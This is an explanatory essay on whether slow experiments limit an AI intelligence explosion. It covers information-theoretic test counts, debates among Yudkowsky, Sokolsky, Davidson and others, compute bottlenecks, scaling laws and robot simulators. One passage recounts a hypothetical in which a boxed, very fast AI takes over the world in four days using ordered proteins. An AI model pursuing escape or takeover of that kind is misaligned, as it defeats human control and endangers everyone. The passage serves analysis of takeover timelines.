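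Fewer than 20 yes/no questions can't guarantee success, however well they are chosen, because 19 answers have only 524,288 possible combinations, too few for each design to have its own.

Real tests make mistakes, which raises the minimum. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed how to calculate by how much:

$$n \approx \frac{\log_2 N}{1 - H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

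Here $N$ is the number of designs, $p$ is the chance that a test gives the wrong answer, and $n$ is the number of tests needed to be nearly certain of the right design. $H(p)$ is the share of each answer's information that is lost to errors. If the tests are wrong 10% of the time, $H(p)$ is 0.47, so each answer gives 0.53 times as much information as an error-free one, and the minimum number of tests rises from 20 to about 38. If they are wrong half the time, they are no better than coin tosses, and no number of tests is enough.

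Getting close to 38 tests takes careful planning. A less careful experimenter might ask each of the 20 questions seven times and go with the majority. That would take 140 tests and still lead to the wrong design about one time in twenty. A better reasoner could avoid most of the extra hundred tests but couldn't get the total down to ten.

The minimum applies to yes/no tests. A measurement with 1,000 distinguishable results can provide as much information as about ten yes/no tests, so better instruments can reduce the number of tests further.

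Twenty tests take only as long as one if the AI can plan them all in advance, but 20 times as long if it needs each result to plan the next test. Suppose the designs are chemicals, and a mixture works if it contains the right one. The AI numbers the chemicals and writes each number in binary, as a string of 20 zeros and ones. The first mixture contains every chemical with a 1 in the first place, the second every chemical with a 1 in the second place, and so on. Writing 1 for each mixture that works and 0 for each that fails gives the right chemical's number in binary. All 20 tests can run together, provided that half a million chemicals in one flask don't react with each other or become too dilute.

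Now suppose the AI wants to find the right setting on a dial with a million positions, and each test reveals only whether the right setting is higher. It should start in the middle, but it can't choose the second setting until it knows the first result. If each test takes a week, the search takes 20 weeks. The AI can finish sooner only by running more tests in each round:

| Rounds, one after another | Tests in each round | Total tests |
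|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 6 | 9 | 54 |
| 3 | 99 | 297 |
| 2 | 999 | 1,998 |
| 1 | 999,999 | 999,999 |

Shortening the search from 20 weeks to six takes only 34 extra tests, while shortening it from two weeks to one requires almost a million. In other searches, extra tests can't replace the later rounds, just as the tomato breeder can't test the grandchildren of plants she hasn't crossed yet.

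In many searches, no single test can rule out half the candidates either. A padlock with six number wheels has a million combinations, and a failed try rules out only one of them. Even a genius would need about 500,000 tries on average, unless they had some idea of which number the owner would choose.

If that kind of knowledge lets the AI rule out all but 1,000 combinations before it starts, the average number of tries for the padlock falls from 500,000 to 500. When each test can halve the list, the same knowledge only reduces the minimum number of tests from 20 to ten. Prior knowledge is therefore most valuable when each available test rules out few possibilities.

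Anissimov suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. This is mathematically possible, because ten yes/no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, while testing them one at a time could take up to about a thousand attempts. But an AI could do this only if suitable tests exist, or if it already knows enough to rule out most of the possibilities.

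Old data are of limited help because other people chose the questions. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) mentions that basic results in computer science suggest very different learning rates for those who can ask their own questions and those who can't. If 1,000 people had already tried the dial at random, their records would typically narrow the search to about 2,000 positions, and the AI would still need 11 tests. The thousand old tests would replace only nine new ones, and no amount of intelligence could work out the exact position from the records alone. Yudkowsky also thinks that people make very poor use of the evidence they already have, so in practice there may still be plenty to find in it.

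### Are experiments already at their limit?

Loosemore and Goertzel argue that today's experiments must be well short of their maximum speed. In their view, the supply and cost of good scientists strongly limit advanced research. If experiments were also as fast as possible, science would have reached two separate limits at once, which would be a strange coincidence. They think it more likely that if the number of scientists doubled, some of the new ones would find faster ways to experiment. As anecdotal support, they say companies complain that research staff are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow.

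Yudkowsky similarly infers that most laboratories are held back more by their researchers than by their instruments, because they close at night. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute on their telescopes and accelerators. But a closed laboratory may still be full of running experiments, since bacteria keep growing after the biologist has gone home. Where machines do sit idle, the reason may only be that they are cheap compared with night staff.

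The coincidence argument also has an economic problem. Suppose a manager divides $10 million between staff and experiments. If the last $100,000 she spends on staff brings more progress than the last $100,000 she spends on experiments, she moves some money to staff. She stops when both bring the same amount of progress. From then on, more of either would help the laboratory, and this is a result of how she divided the budget rather than a coincidence.

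We should therefore expect a well-run laboratory to be short of scientists, even if slow experiments hold it back just as much. Knowing that twice as many scientists would make faster progress doesn't help either, because we can't infer the effect of a thousandfold increase from that of a doubling, as the substitution table showed.

Loosemore and Goertzel's argument about techniques is stronger. A balanced budget doesn't mean anyone has found the fastest way to do an experiment, and new techniques keep appearing. They think the physical limits lie "further up the road, out of sight", and admit that nobody has a solid basis for saying how far.

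If AI makes thinking very cheap, the manager's budget will no longer be balanced. Yudkowsky expects most investment to move to whatever is scarce, in this case faster instruments and robotic hands. Nobody has had much reason to build instruments that work far faster than the people who use them, so large gains may be possible. But he concedes that building equipment is slower than rewriting an algorithm, and he compares the delay to one in nuclear reactors.

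In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. About 0.6% of the new neutrons came late, from the breakdown of the fragments left by split atoms. Without these late neutrons, the average would have been 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out. Its growth therefore had to wait for them, and it doubled every two minutes. If the average had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

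By analogy, experiments could determine the speed of an intelligence explosion even if they supplied less than 1% of what it needed, as long as the explosion would die out without them. If faster thinking and better software could sustain the explosion by themselves, slow experiments would hardly delay it.

Yudkowsky thinks a fast AI might spend much of its time waiting, but that the wait may not look long from outside. He pictures a civilization locked in a box with a slow internet connection, searching for the quickest way to get better tools. In a footnote, he imagines it taking over the world in four days and complaining that it had to wait 20,000 subjective years for its proteins to arrive. This would require it to think almost two million times faster than a person, and the proteins to work without many rounds of correction.

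### Plans that nobody has tried

Nikita Sokolsky criticizes a later version of the mail-order protein scenario that Kelly mocked. His post *Contra EY* (2022), whose title refers to Yudkowsky, appeared on LessWrong, a forum with many writers on AI risk. Sokolsky accepts that an AI could be far more intelligent than all of humanity, but argues that it would still need at least 30 years of trial and error to develop something so new.

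Sokolsky's evidence is a comparison of engineering projects. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna produced the first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but both projects drew on decades of earlier work. Technologies without much to build on took longer. He counts 27 years from the start of the Wright brothers' work to the first mass-produced aeroplane, and 36 years from the first synthetic mRNA vaccines to a mass-produced one.

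Several commenters on *Contra EY* objected to the dates. One noted that about 200,000 aircraft served in the First World War, which would shorten the aeroplane's interval from 27 years to about 15. Another argued that some of the other intervals include long periods with little pressure to make progress. More seriously, the totals combine time spent thinking, waiting for tests, raising money and building factories. To apply Amdahl's law, we need the share of that time that faster thinking can't reduce, and we can't get that from a total.

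Sokolsky's argument is stronger where a plan depends on facts that nobody has measured. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process*, another LessWrong post, points out that an experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time, because chips behave very predictably when used as specified. Nobody has a catalogue of well-studied parts for nanomachines. An AI could design a nanomachine on paper, but it wouldn't know how the parts behave.

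One commenter replied that an AI could choose designs that are easy to predict. If the energy needed to break a chemical bond varies by 5% in ways that are hard to calculate, a machine can apply 10% more than the average. Engineers do something similar when they build a bridge to carry more than its expected load. But a safety margin only helps if you know roughly how wrong you could be. It doesn't protect against a side reaction that nobody has thought of, and chemists often can't predict even simple reactions without trying them.

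The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 had never had a full nuclear test. Its designers chose a very simple mechanism, a gun that fired one piece of uranium into another, and they were confident that it would work. They were less confident in the more complicated plutonium bomb, so they tested one in the New Mexico desert first. They avoided a full test of the uranium bomb by testing its parts and accepting worse performance. The design still depended on years of measurements of uranium and many test firings of the gun, and the bomb used its scarce uranium very inefficiently.

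Another reply to Sokolsky was that an AI could include backups in its plan. A plan with 20 steps, each 94% likely to succeed, has a 29% chance of working. If every step has an equally reliable, independent backup, the chance rises to 93%. As with the seven mouse tests, this calculation is wrong if one unknown fact would ruin both a step and its backup.

*Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* disputes the claim that repeated trial and error is the only approach to design that works. In the discussion of Sokolsky's post, a commenter observed that after people discover something by trial and error, they often see how they could have worked it out without the experiments. This is almost always true in software, where nearly every crash looks avoidable afterwards. But programmers still can't build large systems without running them and seeing what breaks.

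Programmers in principle have all the facts, because they can read the code and the rules of the language. They test because they can't follow all the consequences, and a better reasoner could follow more of them. A nanomachine designer lacks some of the facts, and better reasoning can't supply them. AI research has both problems to some degree. Developers can read all the training code, but they still have to train a large neural network to find out in detail what it will learn.

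## How quickly can AI research test its own ideas?

The typical experiment in AI research is a training run. How long researchers wait for its result depends on how much computation it needs and how many chips are available.

Experiment compute is the computing power an AI developer uses to test ideas, rather than to train or serve its final models. It makes up most of the computing in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the rest went to training that never fed directly into a public product.

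A fast AI could get more out of the same chips than human researchers by running tests one after another instead of all at once. Suppose a laboratory has 100 chips and 100 ideas, and each test needs ten days on one chip. Running all the tests side by side takes ten days. Giving each test all 100 chips in turn also takes ten days, at 2.4 hours per test, but lets the researchers use each result to choose the next test. People would struggle to digest a result and write a new test every 2.4 hours, day and night, but a fast AI could do it.

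Extra chips can shorten a single run only so far, because a neural network learns in small steps, each starting from the result of the last. A run of a million steps at one second per step takes almost 12 days, no matter how many chips the laboratory has or how fast its researchers think.

AI systems that do research need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. In a software-only intelligence explosion, the stock of chips is fixed, so using more of them to run AI researchers leaves fewer for experiments.

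### From minutes to decades

The fastest experiments change only the tools around a model, such as its instructions or the programs that let it search files and run code. An AI agent can rewrite a tool and try it on sample tasks within minutes or hours, without training anything. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, takes hours to weeks. Pretraining, the initial training on an enormous amount of text, takes weeks or months. DeepSeek reported that pretraining its V3 model in 2024 took just under two months on 2,048 chips.

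New chips take longer, commonly two or three years from the start of design to use in data centres. Google took only 15 months with its first AI chip. Manufacturing takes about three months, during which each silicon wafer goes through more than a thousand processing steps. If the finished chips have a serious fault, the designers have to correct it and wait for the factory to make them again.

Better chips eventually need better lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns on the silicon. Researchers first made images with extreme ultraviolet light in the mid-1980s. The Dutch company ASML shipped prototype machines in 2006, and phones with chips printed this way went on sale in 2019. Experiments took up only part of those 30-odd years, because ASML also had to raise money and find suppliers who could make the mirrors and the light source.

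| What changes | Rough time for one loop | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Tools around a model | minutes to hours | trying sample tasks |
| Fine-tuning | hours to weeks | a short training run |
| Pretraining | weeks to months | a long training run |
| Chip design | two to three years | design, checking, about three months in the factory |
| Lithography machine | a decade or more | new optics, light sources and suppliers |

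A software-only explosion needs only the loops in the top three rows. Even so, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists months-long training runs and the shortage of compute for experiments as two major obstacles. It suggests that better algorithms could shorten the runs. It cites an Epoch estimate that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

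A developer can't get the full benefit of an efficiency gain in both shorter training runs and better models. If training becomes four times as efficient, the developer can train an equally good model in a quarter of the time, or a much better model in the same time. Halving the length of the run while doubling the effective amount of training takes the whole fourfold gain. At the historical rate, human researchers needed 16 months to achieve a gain of that size. An intelligence explosion in which training runs keep getting shorter therefore requires larger efficiency gains than one in which they stay the same length.

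If each training loop doubles capability, as in the earlier table of shortest possible loops, progress can be very fast even if the loop never takes less than three months. But whether each loop could double capability on a fixed stock of chips depends on how much AI can learn from the experiments those chips can run.

### What the laboratories' budgets reveal

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and they looked at how the ratio of computation to staff responded.

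In one study, the estimated elasticity of substitution between thinking and raw computation was 2.58, which means that more thinking can easily make up for a shortage of chips. When the study replaced raw computation with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning tests close in size to a laboratory's largest training runs, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the study's model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

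A hypothetical laboratory shows how the same history can give both answers. Suppose the price of computation falls to a tenth, wages stay the same, and the laboratory buys 100 times as much computation per researcher. Measured by computation, its elasticity is 2. Now suppose its largest models have also grown 100-fold. A test at 1% of full size then needs 100 times as much computation, at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. The laboratory still runs as many of these tests per researcher as before, despite the higher cost, so its elasticity measured by tests is zero.

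The data can't show which description is right. The staff numbers include people in operations and sales, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training each year, based on a news outlet's report of that ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

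This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant from year to year, and the paper acknowledges that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Research compute drops out of that estimate because it is a constant fraction of training compute, which the calculation already controls for. The −0.10 therefore reflects only how staff numbers moved with wages and chip prices. The 2.58 has a different problem, which is that laboratories bought more computation partly because larger models worked better, and they might have done so even if the price had fallen less.

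The result also depends heavily on the choice of data and method. The estimate falls from 2.58 to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with another way of calculating the price of computation. A value below 1 implies a ceiling, although the paper describes this result as "qualitatively similar". Neither estimate is strong enough evidence to change anyone's view much.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) suggests giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much each researcher achieves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

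### Could AI manage without more chips?

In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson says he thinks a chip shortage probably wouldn't stop a software-only explosion until its late stages. He doubts estimates from other industries and also gives several arguments about AI research itself.

He starts from the fact that better algorithms reduce the computation that experiments need. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach some level of ability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. The number of experiments it can run therefore grows during the explosion, even though the number of chips doesn't.

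A sceptic can answer that old levels of ability don't matter, because the laboratory wants to know what will improve its next model. To find out, it may need tests at, say, 1% of the size of its largest run. Such a test always takes 1% of the chips that run uses, so better algorithms don't let the laboratory run more of these tests.

Davidson replies that the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but he sees no sign that it did.

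This is decent evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence against one of, say, 0.7, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period and could have made up for some of the missing experiments. The evidence also depends on researchers being able to measure algorithmic progress separately from the growth of training runs, and there is now reason to doubt that they can.

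Davidson also asks how fast software could improve if unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers had only today's chips. At the elasticity economists found in American manufacturing, it could improve five or six times as fast as it does today. He finds anything below ten times implausible, because such researchers could be much better than today's at designing experiments and stopping them early.

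Stopping failing experiments early could free up a lot of computing time. Suppose nine ideas in ten fail, and a good enough researcher can recognize a failure after a tenth of the run. Testing 100 ideas would then take ten full runs and 90 short ones, equivalent to 19 full runs instead of 100. The same chips could test about five times as many ideas. This doesn't help with ideas that look bad at first but work later in the run.

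Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at choosing what to do next in research. Cunningham and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the result doesn't measure how many experiments a better decision saves.

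Finally, Davidson points out that there are many ways to improve AI, including better tools and better data, and an explosion needs only one of them to work. A shortage of compute would prevent an explosion only if it blocked all of them. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is more sceptical in his Interconnects essay *State of play of AI progress*. He expects AI to become far better than people at completing coding tasks and finding bugs, but he thinks the software it works on will remain subject to largely the same constraints.

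Ho and Whitfill show that a fixed supply of chips could prevent an explosion even if the pace of research has no ceiling. AI that improves its own software can keep accelerating only if software efficiency more than doubles each time research input doubles. Their growth rates for OpenAI from late 2022 imply a return just under 1, but staff and chips were growing together in those years. They estimate that chips account for about two-thirds of research spending. With that weight and an elasticity of substitution between research labor and chips of exactly 1, doubling the labor while chips stay fixed raises research input by only 26%. This cuts the return to a third, and with the same adjustment all their other estimates are also below 1.

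Davidson judges that, at the same elasticity, returns are well above the level needed for an explosion. So people could agree on the elasticity and still disagree about whether an explosion would happen.

He puts the chance of a software-only explosion at 10% to 40%, despite the compute bottleneck. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) in less than a year, with no new hardware. If efficiency triples every year, as one common estimate suggests, the same increase takes ten and a half years. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses simulations and finds a less extreme outcome. It concludes that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as today and might be more than ten times as fast, but wouldn't be 30 times as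 fast without a major new paradigm. The paper warns readers not to trust the exact numbers.

### Do small runs predict large ones?

This dispute depends mostly on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, a laboratory can run 1,000 tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed reduction in test size like this doesn't affect whether an intelligence explosion happens. The reduction would matter if AI kept getting better at extrapolating, so that ever smaller tests were enough.

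The compute savings depend heavily on how small the tests can be. When researchers shrink the model and its training data together, a half-size run uses a quarter of the compute of a full one. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) calculates that five runs at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of full size together use 55% of the compute of a full run, with the smallest using 1%.

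To get from small runs to large ones, researchers use scaling laws, such as this one:

$$L = \epsilon + \frac{a}{p^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{d^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, $p$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and $d$ is the amount of training data. $\epsilon$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Researchers train a range of small models, fit the five constants to the results, and use them to predict the loss of a large model before training it.

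Extrapolating from small training runs has misled developers before. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded from such runs that developers should increase parameters much faster than data. Developers then built large models and trained them on too little data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to details that especially distort the results of small models, such as how long a run takes to reach its full learning rate.

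In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) think that small models got a bad reputation because researchers hadn't tuned them properly. They fitted scaling laws to models with between 4 and 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on a model with 268 million. The results depended most on how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, they couldn't find a reliable law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256.

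Small models need this much tuning because they are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. But a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one chip, so 256 chips could try all the combinations in that time. An AI would be well suited to such repetitive work.

Good settings also seem to carry over to larger models. *μpscaling small models* (2026) describes a version of the language model GPT-2 that trained well with settings chosen on a model a tenth as wide. Reusing settings saves a lot of computation on tuning, but it doesn't show whether a new idea will still help at the larger size.

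Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on where in a transformer (the design behind today's language models) to put the layers that keep its internal numbers in a reasonable range. Researchers had taken years to settle this question. The small runs gave the accepted answer, that these layers should come before the main calculations, at least as models grow. This result would be stronger evidence for the approach if the answer had not already been known.

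The researchers are cautious about exact predictions because small errors grow with extrapolation. Suppose two methods do equally well in small runs, but the reducible part of the loss falls with computation to the power −0.050 for one and −0.055 for the other. If the better method then gets 10,000 times as much computation, the other would need 2.5 times more than that to reach the same loss. Few small experiments could measure a difference of 0.005 in the exponent. A 10,000-fold increase is plausible, since DeepSeek's V3 has about 2,500 times as many parameters as the largest model in this study and was trained on far more data.

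Lower loss doesn't guarantee the abilities a developer wants. An earlier study that Lourie and colleagues cite found that as few as 39% of the tasks it examined improved predictably with scale. Lourie and colleagues also limit their method to changes in the model, and expect changes in the training data to need different techniques.

Testing ideas is also difficult because an improvement can be worth more at large scale than at small scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known innovations from a small transformer and measured how much extra computation it then needed. Together, the innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and others from the literature explained less than a further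 tenfold gain.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older kind of network, but the innovations together achieved only a 7.9-fold improvement. A laboratory that tests its ideas one at a time in small models will therefore overestimate their combined effect.

Most of the missing progress seems to come from improvements that grow with scale. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the gap was about 77-fold at the training budgets of 2017. For 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over an LSTM. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and the corrected balance between parameters and data for another factor of 3.7.

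Gundlach and colleagues trained no model with more than 29 million parameters, so their evidence that small experiments can mislead is itself extrapolated from small experiments, and the figures for 2023 are uncertain. If those figures are roughly right, they weaken Davidson's argument based on the past ten years. The apparently steady algorithmic progress of that period may owe much to the growth of training runs, and we can't tell how much progress there would have been without it.

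Researchers can still find ideas like the transformer with small experiments. A researcher who compared the two networks at several small sizes would see the gap widen with size and could guess that it would keep widening. The lab would still need a large training run to get the full benefit, and in a software-only explosion its training runs can't keep getting larger.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model:

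$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

$C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. If $T$ is 10, raising $A$ from 2 to 10 raises $C$ from 20 to 100. Raising $A$ further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the better algorithms would need more compute to help. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit ever larger training runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. If they, or an AI, had to work with a fixed stock of chips for a long time, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

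### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. The estimated increase so far is 9% per point. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, so 1% more effort brings about 1% more efficiency, which adds roughly 0.065 points to the index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least another 1%, or about 15% per point.

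The 9% comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. When the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to 9% per point, compounded. The gain would have had to be more than ninefold to reach the threshold.

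Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. They also cite a survey by METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that would be only 2% to 4% per point, though an average would not show any recent increase.

The 15% threshold is no more certain than the 9% figure. One of the estimates they list for the growth of algorithmic efficiency is tenfold a year, counting all stages of training. If that estimate is used and their other inputs stay the same, the threshold drops to about 7%, and 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Research effort has probably also grown faster lately, which would raise the threshold again. Comparing 15% with 9% is therefore a useful way to organize the evidence, but a poor basis for confidence that acceleration is still some way off.

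They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. An AI could become extraordinarily good at optimizing code, where a computer can check each attempt within minutes, while improving slowly at work that takes longer to judge or needs outside data. The gap may not last, because a narrow system might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with both kinds of capability.

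### Fast progress on a short task

Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up code that trains a small language model. The company reported that they made the code run about three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. In September 2026, however, it reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. Anthropic made both measurements itself, and they are compatible because speeding up one task need not speed up overall progress as much.

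The 52-fold speedup is in how fast the finished code runs compared with the code the model started from. It doesn't mean that research goes 52 times faster. A test like this needs plenty of room for improvement so that it can separate good models from better ones, and code that engineers have worked on for years has less. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already gets 50% of the possible performance out of its chips, so nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

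Easy improvements also run out. METR had an AI agent speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of computing. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but their returns fell much more slowly. The agent's results come from a single run, so another run or a different agent might have got further.

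Improving the training code affects only part of the long process of developing a new model. Suppose a developer takes 100 days to get from one model to the next, including five days of work on the training code and 60 days of training. If an AI does the five days' work in an hour and its code shortens the training run by 10%, the developer saves about five days of work and six days of training, so the next model arrives after about 89 days.

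## What can AI learn in games, simulators and virtual worlds?

An AI can test a change to training code by running the code, but to test a way of climbing stairs or gripping a cup, it needs a real or simulated robot. A simulator is a program that uses hand-written rules to imitate part of the world, such as a robot on a staircase. Simulators can save time in two ways, which help with different tasks.

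### Faster copies and more copies

A laboratory can run a simulator faster than real time or run many copies of it at once. For example, one laboratory might run a single simulator 20 times faster than real time, while another runs 4,096 copies no faster than real time.

| | One copy, 20 times faster than life | 4,096 copies at the speed of life |
|---|---|---|
| 11 years of practice at a short task | about 205 days | 1 day |
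| One attempt at a task that lasts a year | 18 days | 1 year |

With 4,096 copies of a simulation, each running 20 times faster than real time, a laboratory would collect 224 years of practice a day. It would still wait 18 days to see how a year-long task ends. If it had to try ten versions of the task, each based on the result of the last, it would wait half a year. Extra copies would let the laboratory run more experiments at once, but it could only shorten a series like this by making each copy run faster.

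Robot researchers have sped up training mostly by running more copies. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) trained 4,096 simulated four-legged robots at once on a single graphics chip. In under 20 minutes, this produced a neural network that could walk a robot over slopes, stairs and obstacles. The robots got about 34 days of practice in total, or 12 minutes each. Each copy ran at roughly the speed of a real robot, so nearly all the time saved came from the number of copies.

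Adding more simulated robots stops helping at some point. The network learned in 1,500 consecutive rounds. In each round, all the robots walked for about half a second, and then the program adjusted the network. If researchers add robots but keep the amount of data per round the same, each robot walks for a shorter time. Below about half a second, the network learned much less well, because such a short walk shows too little of what an action leads to. Rudin and colleagues could simulate about 16,000 robots on their chip, but 2,048 to 4,096 gave the best compromise between speed and quality.

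### When the game is the whole world

Some of the best-known results of simulated practice come from games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of a game and learned by playing against itself. With 5,000 chips generating games, it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a later 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the rest.

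AlphaZero needed about 20 million games of training, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). A person who played one game an hour, day and night, would need almost 2,300 years to play that many.

A simulated game of chess is a real game of chess, so nobody had to check AlphaZero's practice games against anything slower. Kelly's objection to simulations therefore doesn't apply to chess or to other tasks with complete rules, such as proving theorems in a formal language that a computer can check.

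The video game Dota 2 also runs entirely in software, but a match between two teams of five lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI ran its practice matches at half the normal speed because its computers could then run slightly more than twice as many at once, which increased the total amount of practice. Training took 180 days, spread over ten months.

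The game's publisher also kept changing the rules. OpenAI switched to a new version of the game eight days before the match against the champions. Retraining from scratch each time would have taken far too long, so OpenAI's researchers developed ways to carry a trained network over to new versions.

OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five, which won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but 29 teams found ways to beat it. OpenAI had also limited the game to 17 of its 117 characters.

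Around the same time, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation, first to turn a block and then to solve a Rubik's cube. Rudin and colleagues report that training took up to 14 days for the block and several months for the cube. Unlike a simulated chess game, a simulated hand only approximates the real one, so OpenAI's researchers had to test whether the skill worked on the real hand.

### From a simulated robot to a real one

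The walking robot's simulator contains a physics engine, a program that calculates forces and collisions to work out where every part of the robot will be a moment later. Rudin and colleagues advanced the simulation in steps of five thousandths of a second. Fifty times a second, the network received data such as the robot's speed, its joint positions and the height of the ground around it, and chose new joint positions.

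The network gained points when the robot moved at the requested speed and lost points for jerky movements and collisions. Robots that crossed their patch of ground moved on to a harder one. Stair steps, for example, increased in height from 5 to 20 centimetres.

No simulator matches reality exactly, so Rudin and colleagues varied theirs. They gave each robot a different amount of friction with the ground, added errors to its sensor readings, and shoved it every ten seconds. Roboticists call this domain randomization. A network that works on many kinds of simulated ground is more likely to work on real ground, even if nobody has measured its friction. The robot's motors were hard to describe with equations, so the researchers used another neural network to imitate them.

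The researchers then copied the finished network to the real robot, which could walk up and down stairs. However, the robot mapped the ground with laser scans, and the map was often wrong, especially when the robot moved fast. This made the robot less reliable than in simulation, so the researchers limited its speed to 0.6 metres per second. They give success rates only for the simulated robot, which nearly always climbed the tallest stairs it had trained on.

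If a network trained in simulation performs badly at first on a real robot, *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) recommends adjusting the simulator to match the results of tests on the robot, then training the network again. The adjustment may change only a single number, such as the delay before a motor responds. If the simulator is wrong in a more basic way, for instance because it treats a soft arm as rigid, researchers can train another network to predict the differences between simulated and real movements, and use its predictions to correct the simulator. They can also mix recordings from real robots into the training data.

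All these corrections need a real robot, which can't be sped up the way a simulation can. Rudin and colleagues list earlier walking systems that took between 12 and 120 hours to train. Suppose a team spends 120 hours on training and two days on hardware tests in each round. Cutting the training to 20 minutes would make it 360 times faster, but each round would be only about 3.5 times faster.

The team can skip many of the hardware tests if versions that do better in the simulator reliably do better in reality. Suppose three versions of a network succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in simulation, and 60%, 50% and 40% of the time on the robot. The simulator overestimates all three success rates by 30 percentage points, but it ranks the versions correctly, so the team could have picked the best one without a robot. If the real results were 40%, 60% and 50%, the team would have picked the worst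 version, because it had the best results in simulation.

Aljalbout and colleagues describe how to measure this with the correlation between simulated and real results. The correlation is 1 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. When it is low, they point out, researchers have to check most changes on a physical robot, so the simulator saves little time.

### Why is a cup harder than a staircase?

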